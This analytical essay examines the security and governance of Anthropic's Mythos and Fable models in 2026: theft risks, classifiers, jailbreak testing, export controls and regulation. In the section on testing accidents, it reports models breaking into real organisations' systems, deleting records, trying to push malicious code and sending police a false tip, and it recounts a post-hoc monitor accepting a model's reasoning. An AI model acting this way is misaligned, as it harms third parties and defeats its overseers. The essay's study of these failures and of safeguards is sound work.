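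Every additional partner gives attackers another place to try. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in. With n organisations, the probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39 per cent for 50 organisations and 87 per cent for 200. The 1 per cent is invented, but expanding Project Glasswing in June must have raised the risk somewhat, though it also addressed the complaint that too few defenders had the model.

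Monitoring can limit how long an intruder can use the model. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. An intruder's requests may be hard to pick out, though, because many of Anthropic's partners also routinely search for flaws and write exploits.

### Theft of the list of unrepaired flaws

A thief might rather steal the model's findings than the model itself. Anthropic has records of thousands of flaws with no known patch, including many it has not yet reported to maintainers. A thief could use these records without having to search for flaws, and would not have to write an exploit if the record already included one.

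Secret exploits have leaked before. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit behind WannaCry a month before the 2017 attack, and by most accounts the exploit had come from the US National Security Agency.

The findings are also spread across many organizations. Anthropic has its own records, the outside firms see the flaws they check, and each Glasswing partner knows about the flaws in its own products. When Anthropic described its security measures in August, it mentioned model weights and customer data but not the flaw records, though some of the general measures probably protect those too.

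Unlike stolen weights, a stolen list of flaws becomes less useful with every patch. If Anthropic learned of the theft, it could warn all the maintainers at once, although many could not respond quickly. It could also reduce the danger beforehand by reporting confirmed flaws sooner, but this would add to the maintainers' backlogs.

### Accidents during testing

Testers measure how dangerous a model is by switching off its classifiers and asking it to attack something. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records.

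Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to attack imaginary targets in a test environment built by the security company Irregular, and that the environment had no internet connection. Because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, it was connected without either company knowing. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

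The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. None of them needed to find a complex flaw. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate understates how often a model with internet access would attack a real target, because most of Anthropic's test environments have no connection. AISI had a similar accident in an environment it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project,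 and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. The 8 per cent rate may be too high for ordinary tests, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

In July, Anthropic described its own incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for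 both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent such accidents, because testers and some partners use the dangerous version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic says the classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

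### What Anthropic changed by October

By the end of August, Anthropic had software monitoring its cybersecurity tests as they ran. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets an internet connection, the software blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers of unreleased models to check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model explicitly what it must not touch.

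Anthropic then found milder cases outside its cybersecurity tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, including some run by government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. In October the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

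The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every reported case in the company's tests. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would stop an unfamiliar one. Another type of monitor, which reads transcripts after a test, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

Sealing the test environment also makes the test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is.

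### How Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow" (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*).

Fable 5's classifiers check both what a user asks and what the model writes. At launch, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing exploits, so it gives an attacker much less help.

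The classifiers have to judge a request mostly from its wording. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains where the company drew the line:

| Type of request | Example | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Writing secure code or a patch | Fable 5 |
| Probably harmless | Debugging that the classifier can't clearly recognise as safe | Opus 4.8 |
| Useful to both attackers and defenders | Finding vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8 |
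| Clearly harmful | Building a chain of exploits | Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic calls the second row a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin helps catch harmful requests that look innocent. It also makes getting past the classifiers in a small way less useful to an attacker, because the answer they unlock may be harmless.

SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic also treats investigating a break-in and taking apart malicious software as harmless. Fable 5 should therefore help investigators like Hugging Face's, unless the classifiers mistake their work for an attack. Anthropic deliberately gives the weaker model to defenders who want to search for new flaws.

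### How well the safeguards have held up

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful answers rather than one narrow kind. Before the launch, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none.

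The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who tried longer tasks, reports in Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* that Fable 5 handed every step of a real exploitation task to Opus 4.8, even under sustained pressure.

AISI got further. SC Media reports that within a few hours it found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it could also get the model to take several malicious actions in a row, but it did not complete a full, long attack. AISI warned that these were interim results from brief testing, and that the time it needed was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength.

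A long attack is harder partly because the classifiers can block it at any step. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90 per cent of requests, and an attack needs 20 successful requests in a row. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. An attacker can try again after a failure, but each blocked request gives Anthropic another chance to notice the attack. An expert who needs help with only one difficult step is much more likely to succeed than a novice who wants the model to run the whole attack.

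A few days after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report led to the US government's June restriction. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

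The 99 per cent applies to one known technique. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for techniques that nobody has found yet, so a better test is how much damage a new jailbreak does before the developer fixes it. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have drafted a severity scale for this, with four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could do with other available tools?
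- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

The Amazon technique scores low on the first question. AISI's jailbreak appears more serious because it worked on questions about both finding and exploiting flaws.

In tests of Fable 5, two days of work by government specialists produced only a partial bypass of its safeguards. This doesn't support what Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told Information Age, that safeguards on language models don't survive "contact with even the laziest adversary". But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they use them widely.

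That plan depends on Anthropic noticing misuse. In August it found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable models, but customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only a few days in June and then from the start of July. Anthropic also took until August to find the January incident in its own test records. It may watch customers more closely than it watched its tests, but a few weeks without known misuse is only modest evidence that the safeguards work.

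### Harmless requests that the classifiers stop

Even accurate classifiers can interrupt far more honest users than attackers, because honest users are so much more common. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers flag 99 per cent of malicious sessions and 4 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, they would catch 99 of the 100 attackers and interrupt about 40,000 honest users, or roughly 400 for each attacker caught.

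These interruptions fall mostly on certain professions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. The model scored 93 per cent on an ordinary test of graduate-level science when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions that the safeguards stopped, and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The safeguards must therefore have stopped more than a third of the questions. The company's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.1 to 74.9.

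Anthropic has since relaxed the classifiers. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards as strong as the previous version's. If that is right, more than half of the earlier blocks gave no extra protection.

### Checking who is asking

A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may send the same request, so better classifiers can't solve the whole problem. A developer that knows who is asking can give the hospital an answer that it would refuse to give a stranger. By May, for example, Anthropic had started its Cyber Verification Program to let security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber limits access in a similar way.

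Vetting establishes who applied for an account, but someone else may use it later. The French-speaking activist, for example, used access keys stolen from paying customers. A key stolen from a vetted customer would be more useful to an attacker, because the model refuses fewer requests from vetted customers. Anthropic still blocks some requests from approved users, which limits the damage.

Some facts are also hard to check quickly. When the US government told Anthropic in June to exclude foreign nationals, the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking an organisation's professional record takes too long if the organisation has just discovered an intruder and needs access immediately.

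Developers could reduce delays in getting access by approving hospitals, utilities and incident investigators in advance, then giving them wider access only during an emergency. An attacker who stole one of these accounts at any other time would get little more than the public model. Developers would need staff on duty to confirm that an emergency was real, and an attacker might try to fake one.

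### Models that nobody has to ask for

All these controls run on the developer's computers, so they don't restrict anyone who runs GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model on their own hardware. Since late August, attackers have therefore been able to avoid Anthropic's controls by using a less capable model.

Anthropic's controls can still limit access to whatever its models do better than open-weight ones. Under the first question on the severity scale, a jailbreak is minor if it unlocks nothing more than GLM-5.3 offers. A jailbreak of Fable can therefore become less serious simply because someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Blocking the kind of request it lets through then does less to stop attackers but hinders defenders as much as before. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic should keep narrowing its classifiers to focus on the tasks those models still can't do.

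## Who should be told and who should decide

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, what the classifiers on Fable 5 would block and when to relax them. No American law required the company to ask permission for any of this. For eighteen days in June, the US government took over part of the decision, and people have argued since about who should make it.

Separately from reporting flaws, Anthropic decided how much to tell the world about the model. A report to a maintainer describes one mistake in one program, and it has to stay private because an attacker could use it. Disclosing a capability means telling governments or the public what the model can do, such as turn some patches into exploits within hours. That information alone isn't enough to break into a computer, but a bank can use it to decide to install next month's patches within days.

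### What the warnings of March and April achieved

Axios reported that Anthropic warned US officials about Mythos in March. On 7 April, within hours of the public announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them too. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley began testing the model at the officials' urging. The Bank of Canada met large Canadian lenders the next day, and Indian and Japanese authorities held similar meetings later in the month.

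The warnings probably helped the largest banks most, because they also got the model. A small bank that buys its software from a supplier could do little except install patches faster and ask the supplier what it was doing.

Disclosure also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Anthropic published a full system card, the long technical document that normally accompanies a model on sale, even though it was not selling this model to the public. Critics found useful material in it, including the limits of the Firefox test. The UK's AISI ran its own simulated break-ins and published the results, which provided a more independent check. Both checks depended on Anthropic's cooperation, since nobody can test a withheld model unless the developer provides it.

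Attackers also learn from an announcement that a model is worth stealing, and rivals learn that they can build one. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview did so on the day Anthropic announced it. Rivals probably learned less, since OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet for long anyway, because its draft blog post had leaked in March.

Anthropic also gains publicity from its warnings. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks complaining in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos, that Anthropic grabbed headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". Anthropic's system card partly addresses that complaint by reporting test conditions and failures alongside the successes.

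Warnings can also become distorted as people repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces one example to remarks by Senator Mark Warner on 11 June. Warner said the general who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) had stated in a private briefing that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release, but social media users retold the story as a breach of the NSA. The agency has published no account of the test, so outsiders can't tell how well defended the systems were or how far the model got.

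### From a voluntary scheme to a compulsory order

Once governments know what a model can do, they can write rules for it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, which Anthropic had worked on with several departments. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design classified tests and decide how capable a model must be for the scheme to cover it (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026).

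The White House had scaled the order back. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before the planned signing in May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026) notes that the final text disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models.

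Ten days later, late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

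### The grounds for the June order

Two news agencies saw the letter and described it differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg reported, in an article The Straits Times published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the relevant laws. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named the danger the law covers but offered no evidence that these two models had increased it.

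Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports that reading. The company wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only orally. Amazon's researchers had found that jailbreak. IBTimes UK, citing Fortune, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with Bessent.

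The jailbreak is a poor reason for the restriction Lutnick chose. It worked regardless of the user's nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. Fear of foreign intelligence services fits the order better, but it does not explain why Commerce included every ally. The administration may have come to see such models as strategic assets. Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* reports that on the day the restriction ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

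The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), says Commerce invoked a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both apply to exports, but a Fable 5 customer abroad only exchanges text with Anthropic's computers and never receives the model's files. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests the power didn't already cover it.

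Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent process.

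### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites a source who said more than 100 companies and institutions had access. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

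Other developers could not have learned from this episode what would get their models banned. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough for a ban, no company could release a new model, because testers can find one in any model. A workable rule would have to be based, like the draft severity scale, on how much the jailbreak adds to what other available tools can do. By that standard, the Amazon technique did not justify shutting down Fable 5.

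OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials can use testing to find out whether a model is dangerous, but if they choose the customers, they can also decide which companies get a commercial advantage.

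### Developers and their own frameworks

A developer knows its model best and can act before any official has heard of it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview before the United States had a procedure for such models. OpenAI postponed Astra 6.1 in September after it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

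The largest developers have also written frameworks that link a model's abilities to the precautions they promise to take. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model rates "high" if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rates "critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. By these definitions, Mythos Preview clearly reached "high" and may have come close to "critical".

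Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets a threshold for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. Before the general release of such a model, the company has to review the case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set no fixed threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them as a capability to investigate and named phased releases and tiered access as possible responses. Anthropic later took roughly this approach with Mythos.

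These frameworks leave the company to judge whether safeguards are "sufficient" or harm is "severe", even though it profits from the release. It can also rewrite its framework when a rival gets ahead.

Sacks thinks companies will be careful without a law. In September, when Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development, Sacks told them to "go ahead", as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports. He argued that their companies led the field, faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and had customers who wanted predictable models. But most victims of a cyberattack are not the developer's customers. They can sue only if somebody can trace the attack to a particular model, which is hard when the attacker used it to write an exploit and then deleted the record.

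On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an agreement close to Sacks's approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading only its own.

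### The New York hearing

Six days later, the New York City Council questioned several of these companies at a ten-hour hearing. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Council Speaker Julie Menin's office warned of subpoenas. Logan Graham appeared for Anthropic by video. He leads its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

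The company witnesses told the Council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety, according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up* (2026). Menin asked each of them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had left Anthropic in September, testified that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system and asked for a slowdown.

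Graham's job illustrates a problem with letting companies decide. The people who measure how dangerous a model is work for the company that wants to sell it. This arrangement led to caution in April, when Anthropic held the model back after its own staff tested it. But although outsiders hear when a company acts on a warning, they may never learn that it overruled one.

Menin rejected self-regulation and wanted the Council to act first. One proposal would require an outside body to validate some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. That could protect residents from a faulty product, but not from a Mythos-class model, because an attacker abroad can use one to break into a New York hospital even if nobody in the city has deployed it.

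### A government with the power to block

On the day of the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law. The company and its chief executive have since described two versions of this power.

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices, and that later leaked to the press, would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal court. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that an independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request and that the model would have to combine dangerous abilities with insufficient safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill far too weak. Anthropic had always maintained that Congress should override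 state AI laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and thezvi did not think the bill set one. Cimino promised to revise that part.

Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), his plan would let the government use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.

A court would be a good defence against another order like the one in June, because the government would have to produce evidence before it could shut anything down. But courts are slow, and a ruling against a company comes too late if the company has already published the model's weights. An automatic pause before release would avoid that, provided it was short and expired unless officials published their reasons for extending it.

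Sacks fears that any such system would turn into a queue. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences, and predicting that China would win as a result. A queue isn't inevitable, since the backlog would depend on staffing. If five developers each finished a major model every two months, there would be 30 models a year to test. A single government team that needed 30 days for each model could test about 12, so the backlog would grow by 18 a year. Three teams could keep up, but the government might struggle to hire them because private companies pay well for people who can do this work.

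The government's own interests are a concern whether or not Sacks is right. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos in April even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit when few others have the model and flaws stay unpatched. It also helps set the threshold for the voluntary scheme. The Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the June order. But when officials don't publish the criteria they act on, a company they dislike can't tell whether they're punishing it.

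### Evaluators inside the companies

Blocking a release would not have prevented the accidents of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models. Amodei's other proposals address that earlier stage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Such evaluators might have noticed the January break-in that Anthropic's first search missed. The article also mentions a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor.

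Some critics think this is much too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes even a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

Others think the evaluators would be too close to Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The article also reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluations. It predicts that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors.

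An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason not to upset it, though these ties do not show that any evaluation was wrong. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. Applying the rules only to models that reach a threshold on a test of cyber ability would partly address the worry about small competitors. Most start-ups' models would never reach that threshold, and one that did would be as dangerous as a large company's.

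Even an independent evaluator can only establish facts, such as how often a model builds a working exploit and how long its safeguards withstand attack. Deciding how many extra thefts to accept in exchange for wider access is a political choice, and voters can't remove an evaluator who gets it wrong.

### Countries without a say

American voters have some influence over that choice, but people in other countries have none. In April, several foreign officials, including Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, praised Anthropic for limiting access to the model. But Anthropic had given it to large American banks and not to many of their European competitors, and the French company Mistral began developing its own model in response.

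Chinese firms could not use the model. In April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked for access at a conference in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. US officials told the New York Times they were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request, while the Chinese embassy said it knew nothing about it. Anthropic had good reason to refuse, because it had accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for espionage. But the refusal still hurt ordinary users of Chinese software, since Mosk found that firms with access disclosed many more flaws after April than Chinese firms did.

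The June order weakened the position of allied countries because it made foreign companies depend on the Commerce Department, as well as Anthropic, for access. The department restored American organisations' access first. A European bank that has seen this may reasonably prefer a weaker model that it can run on its own computers.

None of the American proposals would help that bank. They would let officials stop a release, but not require a company to give a foreign defender access. Britain has more influence than most countries because AISI has the staff to test new models and developers want its results. Smaller countries could set up a joint institute to gain some of the same influence. Anthropic itself could also scan these countries' critical software and send the owners the results, as it does for Claude Security's customers.
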